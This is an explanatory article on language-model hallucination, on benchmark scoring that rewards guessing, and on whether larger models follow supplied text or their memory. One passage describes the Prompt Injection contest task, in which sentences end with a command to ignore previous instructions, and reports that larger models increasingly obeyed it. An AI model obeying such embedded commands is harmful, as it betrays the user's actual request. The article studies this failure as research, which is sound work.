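Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while silence earns none, so even a one-in-a-hundred guess is worth making. If a wrong answer costs L points, the guess earns p − L(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, an examiner should therefore set the penalty at

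$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last column below gives the average score for a guess that is 60% likely to be right.

| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for an error (L) | Value of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses real user conversations and a ten-point scale. But its instructions suggest 5 or 6 points for a fair answer that contains hallucinations, while "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful.

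Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, scoring 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini now answered almost every question. Its right answers rose by about 6 points and its wrong answers by about 56. Only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right, so it had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer.

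### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the marking scheme in the question, which they call an open rubric. A question might end with an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. Developers could add such instructions to the tests they already use, and a model would have to guess or abstain according to the stated threshold.

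They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models and a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers a question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they disagree, it abstains, or picks the better answer when the instructions forbid abstention. Each cell below gives the average score without this check and then with it.

| Model | Marking not stated, no penalty | Marking stated, no penalty | Marking stated, penalty of 1 |
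|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary marking, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer who cares about the ranking has a reason to leave it out. Yet it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, though it also lowered the model's accuracy by 7 points. When the marking is stated, the check helps every model in both columns.

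The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage this method. It doesn't show that any developer has rejected such a method for that reason, and nobody has trained two otherwise identical models under the two marking schemes to compare how often they guess. Instructions also had a limited effect. The models mostly abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Either training has made guessing a habit that a sentence in the prompt can't undo, or the models are poor at estimating their own chances of being right.

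### How often current models guess

A comparison of two Google models suggests that how often a model guesses depends on more than how much it knows. Artificial Analysis measured nearly the same accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro (56%) and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro (55%), on the original AA-Omniscience, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, the same as for the less knowledgeable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 points lower, according to the same site's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

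On these figures, wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to about 23%, while right answers fell by a single point. Google hasn't published what it changed, but greater knowledge can't be the explanation. xAI's models changed even more. The Decoder gives a rate of 64% for Grok 4 in late 2025, and Artificial Analysis found 17% for Grok 4.20 in spring 2026.

Very different kinds of models now have the lowest rates. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have a rate of 4%, half that of the tiny LFM3-1.7B. On the older version, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the revised test, has a far higher rate.

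Whether that makes Fable 5.2 unreliable depends on how much a wrong answer matters. It gets 79% of answers right and about 12% wrong, for a net score of 67. That score would fall to about 43 if the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 instead of 1. With a penalty of 9 it would be about −29, worse than declining every question. The test doesn't specify any such penalty to models, so Fable 5.2 might do better if the penalty were stated.

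Some rankings now penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the overall Intelligence Index and the absence of hallucination 5%. With these weights, a model that gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50% raises its expected score by guessing on a further question only if the guess is more than about 67% likely to be right.

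However, the formula can lower a very accurate model's score when it gets more answers right. If Fable 5.2 replaced an abstention with a right answer, its combined score would fall slightly, because the same number of wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

Older research gave more reason to expect larger models to guess. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that larger models often answered wrongly where smaller ones had avoided answering. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) found that weaker models tended to repeat themselves when unsure, while stronger ones invented facts. The low rates of the newest Gemini models suggest that greater size does not always lead to this tendency.

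### Citations, with and without search

Short questions make abstention easy. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers in conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. In the first three fields, they told models to cite a source for every factual claim. A separate system then looked up each source, retrieving the full text where possible, and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. In programming, a whole response counted as a hallucination if it contained, for example, a nonexistent package or function.

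Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0%, and GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode had a rate of 53.8%. With search, the rates fell to 30.2% and 38.2%. Some press reports have confused these figures. The rate of about 30% applies only to Opus 4.5 with search. The percentages overstate the number of false statements, because a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited page doesn't support it.

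Search eliminated most invented sources. On the research questions, it reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But the cited source still didn't support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims, down from 73.8% without search. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open the PDF files they found, so they often cited papers without having read the full text.

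Larger models did better in this test. Without search, the average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Among the Claude models, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus, the largest. Since the instructions asked for detailed, cited answers, these gains probably come more from greater knowledge than from greater willingness to abstain.

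In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues tested abstention directly by asking models short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. Models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that real but obscure items leave a faint trace in the training data, enough to favour guessing over abstaining. If so, a larger model could give wrong answers to some questions that a smaller one declined, because it recognises more names without having learned much about them.

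### Impossible algorithms and invented packages

Models are much less cautious about invented things when a user asks them to write code. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open models 270 impossible requests of two kinds. Some asked for tasks that no program can perform, such as counting the exact number of distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others depended on a plausible but nonexistent name, such as a request to load settings with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that nobody has published. Sixteen of the 17 models wrote code for that request anyway. The table gives the share of requests on which models of each size did this.

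| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent name | Missing npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The last column covers packages for JavaScript, which developers download from the npm registry, and for Rust. Invented package names are a security risk because an attacker can register a package under a name that models often make up and wait for developers to install it.

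The size groups contain different model families, and the researchers ran compressed versions of the models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the rows differ in more than size. The two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size, tied overall. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on nonexistent names (80% against 79%).

Textbooks state well-known impossibilities, so a larger model is more likely to have stored them, but no text lists the software packages that don't exist. A model can rule out a package only if it has memorised nearly all the real ones, which is much harder. A model without that memory could still reply that it doesn't recognise the name and suggest checking the registry.

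Models seldom do this, although they could be much more cautious without often refusing valid requests. On 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, the 17 models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses. In about 19% of the ungrounded responses across all requests, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. The share was 4% for the two oldest models and 29% for the three with the lowest hallucination rates. These percentages are rough, because human raters and the automated judge agreed on this type of label only 67% of the time. They still fit the view that some models can detect a problem and produce an answer regardless.

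The wording of a request also mattered. Models wrote ungrounded code on 64% of requests that presented the task as routine work on internal documentation, but on 43% of those from someone who claimed to be learning the language. This may partly explain why models were more careful with the invented artworks and papers, which came up in plain questions. MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, had the lowest overall rate, 23%. But on 28 of the 361 possible and impossible requests, it used its whole text allowance on reasoning and gave no answer.

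### Signals inside the model

A model can abstain at the right times only if something in it distinguishes learned information from made-up information. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) looked for such a signal in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They gave models pairs of factual and hallucinated statements, recorded each model's internal state at the last token as a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart using those numbers.

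The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated statement a higher score than a randomly chosen factual one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Across 25 models, AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.91 for those with fewer than 2 billion parameters and close to 0.98 for one with 70 billion. Statement length alone gave at most 0.61, so the probes weren't simply detecting longer statements.

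In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues found that most of the signal lay in the difference between the average internal state for factual statements and the average for hallucinated ones. When they removed the direction of that difference from the data, detection fell to 0.499, which is chance. In one of the models, pushing the internal state along this direction worsened answers to a truthfulness test, and removing the direction improved them. This suggests that the signal affects the model's behaviour as well as making hallucinations detectable.

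This is the same task as judging in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, and larger models appear to be better at it. If the models already contain the needed information, later training could in principle teach them to use it to decide when to abstain, without teaching them any new facts. They might then decline many of the questions they now answer wrongly.

But the probes judged statements that the researchers supplied, and a model that needs to abstain has to judge its own. Lee and colleagues tried this in a small pilot with 817 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. A full probe scored 0.943 on supplied statements, but the direction found in those statements scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than chance. The directions also differed almost completely from one dataset to another. A probe trained on a model's own answers might still work, but the improvement with size doesn't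 yet show that larger models can recognise their own made-up answers. The check that compares two answers is more direct evidence that they sometimes can, because GPT-5 avoided about two thirds of its errors that way without learning anything new.

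## The view that larger models trust memory over the text they are given

When a model lacks facts or guesses at them, a developer can supply a document that contains the answer, as search tools and many company chatbots do. This helps only if the model follows the document, and some researchers argue that larger models do so less reliably when the document contradicts their memory. They argue that storing more knowledge makes models confabulate less but also makes their stored answers harder to override. A model might then give an outdated answer despite being shown an up-to-date news report, as when GPT-3.5 named Jack Dorsey as the head of Twitter.

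### A contest for tasks that get worse with size

The first clear version of this argument came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Each entry included at least 300 test items and scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the items on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to check that entrants hadn't just exploited quirks of GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded none of the larger prizes, worth up to $100,000, mainly because entrants had not shown convincingly that the failures would matter in real use.

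Three of the winning tasks set a familiar answer against the one that the prompt requires:

| Task | Example | Required answer | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions" | prios | priors |
| Memo Trap | Finish a quote so that it ends in "heavy": "Absence makes the heart grow …" | heavy | fonder |
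| Redefine | Redefine π as 462, then give its first digit | 4 | 3 |

Human checkers agreed with the required answer on every item they sampled from these tasks. The organisers scored each model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the misspelling, while larger ones corrected it more often. Accuracy recovered somewhat among the largest models in several series, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only series whose largest model beat its smallest. The results for Redefine were noisier. In every series, the smallest model scored above chance and the largest did worse than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model scored at or below chance.

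Memo Trap showed the most consistent decline, with accuracy falling steadily as size increased in most model series. Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM improved slightly among their largest models, but both still went from above chance to below it. In results supplied by OpenAI, GPT-4 and an early fine-tuned version of it both scored below chance, meaning they chose the familiar ending more often than not. GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

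### When a stronger memory wins

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that a small model, going only by the words "Absence makes the heart grow", considers "fonder" 100 times as probable as "heavy". The instruction to end in "heavy" then multiplies the odds of that word by 1,000, so the model prefers "heavy" by ten to one. A larger model has learned the proverb more thoroughly and considers "fonder" 100,000 times as probable. If the instruction has the same effect as before, this model prefers "fonder" by 100 to one. In general,

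$$\log \frac{P(\text{heavy})}{P(\text{fonder})} = \log I - \log M$$

where M is how strongly memory favours the familiar word and I is the factor by which the instruction shifts the odds towards the required one.

Prediction training increases M, because the proverb nearly always ends the same way in ordinary text. It can also increase I, because a model that uses earlier text well makes better predictions. A larger model becomes less faithful only if M grows faster than I. McKenzie and colleagues found it hard to predict whether larger models would learn when to give the prompt more weight or whether patterns from training would increasingly dominate their output.

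The contest also produced some evidence that doesn't depend on comparing sizes, because Anthropic provided snapshots of its base models at 15 points in training, from 34 million to 400 billion tokens. On Memo Trap and Redefine, small models tended to improve throughout training, while large ones tended to improve at first and then get worse. This fits the idea that a large model first learns to use the prompt, and later learns the proverb or the digits of π so well that it relies on memory instead of the prompt.

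The organisers gave some models up to 72 worked examples in the prompt, which improved the trend on most tasks. But accuracy still fell with model size on Memo Trap in Anthropic's base models and on Redefine in DeepMind's Gopher series.

On Resisting Correction, the decline with size was stronger in two series of models that had been trained to follow instructions. Anthropic had trained one by reinforcement learning on human preferences, and OpenAI had fine-tuned the other on sample answers that people rated highly. People may prefer answers with correct spelling, in which case this training would encourage a model to fix the typo. The test format may also have contributed, because Anthropic's models were designed for input in dialogue form and the organisers gave them plain text.

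McKenzie and colleagues also attribute results on a task called Prompt Injection to strong memory, but these are weaker evidence for the view. The model has to capitalise a series of sentences without obeying any commands in them, and the last sentence is a command to ignore previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarfs. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ training operations and then declined, as models became able to follow the injected command. That command is part of the supplied text, so a model can fail by following the wrong instruction in its context, without relying on remembered facts or phrases.

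A coding experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, which the contest's organisers cite, is closer to Redefine. It swapped the names of two built-in Python functions, and larger models completed the resulting programs less accurately.

These results come from an early generation of models. Apart from GPT-4, all of the contest's models date from 2022 or earlier, and most were base models that answered without writing out any reasoning. The contest's range ended at 10²³ training operations, about a twenty-fifth of what Google used for its largest PaLM model in 2022. Some of the declines later reversed in larger models. The items were also very short and only required choosing a single word or digit, so we can infer little from them about how a model treats a page of evidence.

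### Whole passages that contradict well-known facts

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 instruct models from 2024 or earlier on much longer texts. For each of about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions, GPT-4o wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for one wrong option. One question is why a tree branch floats on water. Its passage describes the magnetic properties of wood and the early shipbuilders who used them, so the faithful answer is that wood is magnetic. The prompt included an instruction to use only the information in the passage.

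GPT-4o gave the scientifically correct answer to 96.3% of the questions without a passage, but gave the passage's answer to only 47.5% when it had one. People scored 95% when they used the passages to answer a sample of the questions, so the passages were usually clear. Some may have been unclear, because a stricter automatic check found the exact wording of the intended answer in only 68.9% of them, but the gap persisted on the passages that met this check.

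Ming's team conclude that larger models are not necessarily more faithful, which is weaker than finding that they are less faithful. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so its score can't establish a trend. Larger models mostly do better on two other parts of the test. In one, the researchers removed the answer from a passage, and the model had to reply "unknown". In the other, they supplied documents with different answers, and the model had to reply "conflict". The table gives the percentage of correct replies for the smaller and larger model in each family.

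| Family | Parameters | Answer removed | Documents conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 → 70 billion | 30.8 → 48.2 | 23.7 → 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 → 70 billion | 38.8 → 49.1 | 37.2 → 56.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 → 27 billion | 50.7 → 54.8 | 27.1 → 24.9 |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 → 14 billion | 13.4 → 25.3 | 2.6 → 4.0 |
| Command R | 35 → 104 billion | 40.9 → 40.1 | 44.3 → 51.1 |

The larger model did better in eight of the ten comparisons. Neither task requires a model to set aside a firmly stored fact. If greater size does harm faithfulness, it probably does so only when the text contradicts the model's memory.

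*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested such contradictions with a set of questions called ConFiQA. The researchers collected Wikidata facts about popular subjects, which models would probably remember well. GPT-4 wrote true passages around these facts, and the researchers then replaced the key name with a false one of the same type. In one example, the passage says that the footballer Bobby Moore was American and that President Željko Komšić leads the United States. When asked for the head of state of Moore's country, a model that follows the passage would answer Komšić, while one that relies on memory would answer Charles III.

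Each of the three versions of the test has 6,000 questions. Each cell below shows the percentage of responses that followed the text, then the percentage that gave the real-world answer.

| Model | Single fact, altered | Chain with one altered fact | Chain with every fact altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 61.5 / 25.6 | 45.4 / 26.8 | 38.8 / 24.7 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 55.3 / 29.0 | 43.0 / 33.7 | 35.3 / 28.0 |
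| Llama 3, 8 billion | 35.8 / 44.3 | 30.6 / 44.1 | 21.7 / 33.4 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 / 56.7 | 8.1 / 48.6 | 1.6 / 30.3 |

The larger Llama 2 model followed the text less often in all three versions and gave the real-world answer more often. But this is the only comparison of two sizes from one generation, the difference is between 2 and 6 points, and Bi and colleagues call for more experiments to confirm the trend. The difference between generations was much larger. Llama 3 followed the text 26 points less often on single-fact questions than the smaller Llama 2 model, and size can explain very little of that drop because Llama 3 has only slightly more parameters.

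The scoring may exaggerate how often the strongest models failed. A response counted as faithful only if it gave the text's answer without also mentioning the real one. A model that replied that Moore was American according to the passage, but in fact British, would not have counted as faithful, even though it reported the passage accurately. More knowledgeable models can notice more of the text's errors, so they may be marked down more often for pointing them out.

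Prompt wording also mattered more than the difference in size. A prompt from Zhou and colleagues, which presents the passage as someone's opinion and stresses the instructions, raised Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters from 24.0% to 58.0% on single facts. It raised the smaller Llama 2 model from 61.5% to 77.3% but lowered Llama 3 from 35.8% to 32.7%. Bi and colleagues also trained models on pairs of answers, rewarding the one that followed the text over the one from memory. This raised the smaller Llama 2 model to 92.3% and Qwen2 to 74.3%. The models could therefore find the text's answer in many cases where they had first given a different one.

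### Squeezing a text through a larger model

The biggest decline with size comes from a different task, compressing documents. Long documents take a lot of computation to process, so some systems use one model, the compressor, to turn a document into a short series of vectors (lists of numbers). A second model, the decoder, works from the vectors instead of the words. *When Less is More* (2026) tested whether larger compressors preserve a text better.

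The experiments used compressors built from five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four Llama 3.2 models, with 1 to 90 billion. Each model was trained to shrink text by factors of 4, 16 and 64, for a total of 27 setups. At a factor of 16, the compressor turns every 256 tokens into 16 vectors. The decoder in the main experiments was the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its parameters stayed fixed while the compressors trained. Training gave equal weight to rebuilding the original passage from the vectors and predicting the passage that came next in the document.

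The researchers then looked for two kinds of error. In what they call knowledge overwriting, the model replaces a fact in the text with one from memory, so "the white strawberry" becomes "the red strawberry". They measured this with questions about deliberately altered facts in 1,954 passages, some from Ming and colleagues' test. In semantic drift, the model changes the meaning by rephrasing when rebuilding the text, so "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice", although nothing in memory favours either version. They tested for drift with about 21,000 questions, such as who did what to whom or which items were on a list.

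The table shows results at a factor of 16. BLEU, a standard measure of overlap in words and short phrases, is 1 when the rebuilt text is identical to the original. The other two columns give the share of questions answered correctly from the rebuilt text.

| Compressor | BLEU | Altered facts | Relations and details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
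| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Accuracy on altered facts fell from 0.82 to 0.67 between the smallest and largest Qwen compressors, and from 0.82 to 0.65 between the Llama compressors with 3 and 90 billion parameters. BLEU scores, which measure word overlap, barely changed, because one wrong colour or a swapped pair of names leaves nearly all the words in place.

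Among the Qwen compressors, however, accuracy on altered facts hardly changed up to 8 billion parameters and then dropped. At a compression factor of 4, the largest compressors were again the worst, but by smaller margins. At a factor of 64, where most of the text was lost, the 0.6-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen compressors tied at 0.52, and the 4-billion-parameter one did best.

The Llama results are also harder to interpret because accuracy drops at the same point that the type of model changes, between 3 and 11 billion parameters. The 11- and 90-billion-parameter models were built to process images as well as text, and the researchers removed the image components before training. The two smaller models needed no such change.

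A stronger memory can't be the whole explanation either. On ordinary web pages with no altered facts, accuracy on relations and details fell from 0.82 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen compressor to 0.57 with the 32-billion one, a bigger drop than on altered facts. The largest compressors apparently lost more detail of every kind, and overwriting could be a side effect of that loss. If the vectors no longer specify the colour of the strawberry, the decoder has to fill it in, and red is the obvious choice. The memory that replaces the text might then come from the decoder, which was the same in every row of the table.

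Stronger decoders did not remove the problem. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen compressor paired with a decoder of the same size scored 0.74 on one of the two sets of altered facts, against 0.81 for a 4-billion-parameter pair. On the other set, the larger pair scored 0.63 and the smaller pair 0.66. The loss also appeared on a more realistic task, MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Answers based on the original text scored 33.3 out of 100, and answers without any text scored 9.1. When the text was compressed by a factor of 4, answers scored 24.1 with the smallest Qwen compressor and 14.6 with the largest.

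The researchers suggest that larger compressors produce vectors that are less specific to the text. They measured how many independent directions the vectors use with a quantity called effective rank:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Here p_i is the relative strength of direction i, and the strengths add up to 1. Vectors that use k directions equally have an effective rank of k. Effective rank rose from 857 in the smallest Qwen compressor to 1,169 in the largest. The researchers interpret this to mean that vectors spread across more directions are also closer to plausible alternatives, such as the usual colour of a strawberry. Removing the weakest directions from the 8-billion-parameter compressor raised its accuracy on altered facts from 0.893 to 0.910, still below the 4-billion-parameter compressor's 0.941. Removing more directions lowered the score to 0.780.

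How the compressors were trained may also have contributed. Larger compressors reached a lower training penalty on the combined task, but half of that task was predicting the next passage, for which the gist of a text may be more useful than its exact wording. The researchers varied the balance between the two goals only for the compressors with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so they can't rule out that a different balance would help the largest. They also list the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, for all sizes, although larger models usually need a lower one.

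*When Less is More* is useful to anyone building a compression system, but it is weak evidence about a chatbot with the full document in its context. In the study, each vector had to stand for 4 to 64 tokens, and a different model had to work out what those tokens were. A model that reads a document normally can refer back to the word "white" whenever it produces a new token. Li and colleagues' finding that larger models more often correct altered documents, as in the summary about Confucius, bears more directly on this kind of reading.

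### Stored facts in the feed-forward layers

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have traced much of a model's stored knowledge to the feed-forward networks. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, use a formula that shows how such a network can act as a memory:

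$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(x \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

The vector x is the model's internal state at one token. Each k_j is a pattern, and σ turns the match between x and that pattern into a weight. The network adds the associated content v_j in proportion to the weight. If a document states that Einstein was born in France, attention can carry "France" to the point where the model answers. A feed-forward network that matches the pattern for Einstein's birthplace may add "Germany" at the same point.

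Huang's team measured the share of these patterns that were active in each layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, comparing answers that agreed with a reference passage with answers that contradicted it. The share was higher for the contradicting answers, mostly in layers 20 to 29, near the end of the network. Suppressing the feed-forward networks most associated with the contradicting answers made those answers less probable, which suggests that these networks help to produce them.

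The researchers obtained the answers by asking the model each question several times without the passage and taking the most common reply. The model's memory was therefore wrong when its answer contradicted the passage and right when its answer agreed. This weakens the comparison, because higher activity might accompany faulty recall whether or not a passage is present.

Suppression weakened the model's use of the passage as well as its memory. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Suppression raised the perplexity of the correct answers about ninefold without the passage, from 28 to 262, and about sixfold with it, from 7 to 47. The team repaired this with further training on questions paired with passages.

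Training alone produced most of the reduction in remembered answers. Across six sets of questions, the original model gave its remembered answer in about 10.9% of cases even with the passage available. Training alone reduced this to 7.0%, and training with eight feed-forward networks switched off reduced it to 6.2%. The share of answers that matched the passage was 69.5% with both training methods.

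Huang and colleagues' main experiments used a single model size, so they show at most how memory can override a text, not whether larger models do so more often. A larger model has more room for stored facts in its feed-forward networks, which could raise M in the earlier formula. It also has more attention capacity for using the text, which could raise I.

### Popular associations that drown out rarer ones

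Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, link model size to a mechanism behind hallucination. They argue that a model's dominant knowledge can obscure less prominent knowledge while it writes, which leads it to make up details. For example, a model asked about Paris, Texas, might answer about the French capital, because "Paris" means the French city in most training text.

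The researchers report that the rate of factual hallucination increases linearly with the logarithm of the knowledge's popularity and with the logarithm of model size. All else being equal, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters should therefore raise the hallucination rate by as many percentage points as going from 10 billion to 100 billion.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that larger models invent fewer academic references, but both can be true if overshadowing matters mainly when a popular association competes with the correct answer. A larger model may have stored more about Paris, Texas, and so answer more direct questions about it correctly, while its association between "Paris" and France has grown even more. Overall accuracy would then rise with size even as this kind of error became more common.

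Zhang and colleagues also developed a decoding method, which changes how a model selects its next token, to counter the effect. They report improvements of 27.9% on their own test of overshadowing, 13.1% on Memo Trap and 18.3% on NQ-Swap, a set of questions about passages with substituted names. Such a method can recover "heavy" only if the model already gives that word a reasonable probability. So in at least some Memo Trap failures, the instruction seems to have affected the model, but too weakly to overcome the proverb.

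## The view that larger models use supplied text better

Supporters of the opposing view accept that memory grows stronger with size, but argue that models also acquire the skill of following odd instructions, or documents that contradict memory, as they grow. In the earlier formula, M keeps rising, but I eventually rises faster. Zhou and colleagues' finding that larger models more readily give up a memorised answer fits this view. On this account, the models that did badly in the Inverse Scaling Prize had memorised the proverbs but were still too small to follow instructions that conflicted with them.

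### A dip followed by a recovery

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, suggested that each contest task combines the task in the prompt with an easier, habitual "distractor" task. In Memo Trap, the distractor is reciting the saying in its usual form. A small model can do neither task, so it scores near chance. A medium-sized model has learned the distractor and scores worse. A large model can also do what the prompt requires, so its score recovers.

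An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen while memory keeps getting stronger. Suppose M and I are both 1 in a small model, so it gives "fonder" and "heavy" equal probability. If M rises to 100 and I to only 10 in a medium-sized model, the probability of "heavy" falls to 9%. If M reaches 1,000 and I reaches 10,000 in a large model, the probability of "heavy" rises to 91%.

Wei and colleagues ran the contest's eleven tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM. By their count, the largest used about 4.5 times the training compute of Chinchilla, the most heavily trained model they compared it with. That is a smaller gap than the contest's rounded range suggests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ten of the tasks.

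| Task | What the model has to do | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem instead of repeating an earlier answer | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
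| Modus Tollens | Draw a valid logical conclusion | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence with its mistake | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Negation QA | Answer a question that contains a negation | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying differently | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | Use a symbol's new meaning | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
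| Into the Unknown | Choose the information that helps answer a question | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The score for the eleventh task, Prompt Injection, is a penalty, so lower is better. It rose from 0.3 in the smallest model to 2.2 at 62 billion parameters, then fell to 1.7.

Wei and colleagues count six of the tasks as U-shaped, but the largest model beat the smallest on only two of them, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. Recovery was partial on Modus Tollens, Resisting Correction, Negation QA and Memo Trap, and McKenzie and colleagues raise the same objection about the last three. On Memo Trap, the largest model still preferred the familiar ending about 60% of the time, and accuracy on Redefine fell at every step. The results are therefore least encouraging on tasks where a memorised phrase or meaning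 conflicts with the prompt. The tasks with full recovery mostly involve misleading examples or an easier calculation.

The account of small models also fits some tasks poorly. The smallest PaLM model scored near chance on Memo Trap, as predicted, but it scored 93% on Resisting Correction and 72% on Redefine. Copying characters from the prompt may be enough to do well on both. The smallest model also had a perfect score on Modus Tollens, but the next larger model scored zero, so this looks more like a fixed preference for one answer than logical reasoning.

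One solved example in the prompt raised the large model's accuracy from 40% to 58% on Memo Trap and from 44% to 69% on Redefine. In a separate comparison, Wei and colleagues used the same example for every question, and adding written reasoning to it raised accuracy from 66% to 83% on Memo Trap and from 65% to 71% on Redefine. The large model could evidently follow these instructions better than it did by default. Larger size still didn't guarantee a better result, because the 62-billion-parameter model reached 90% on Memo Trap with the same help.

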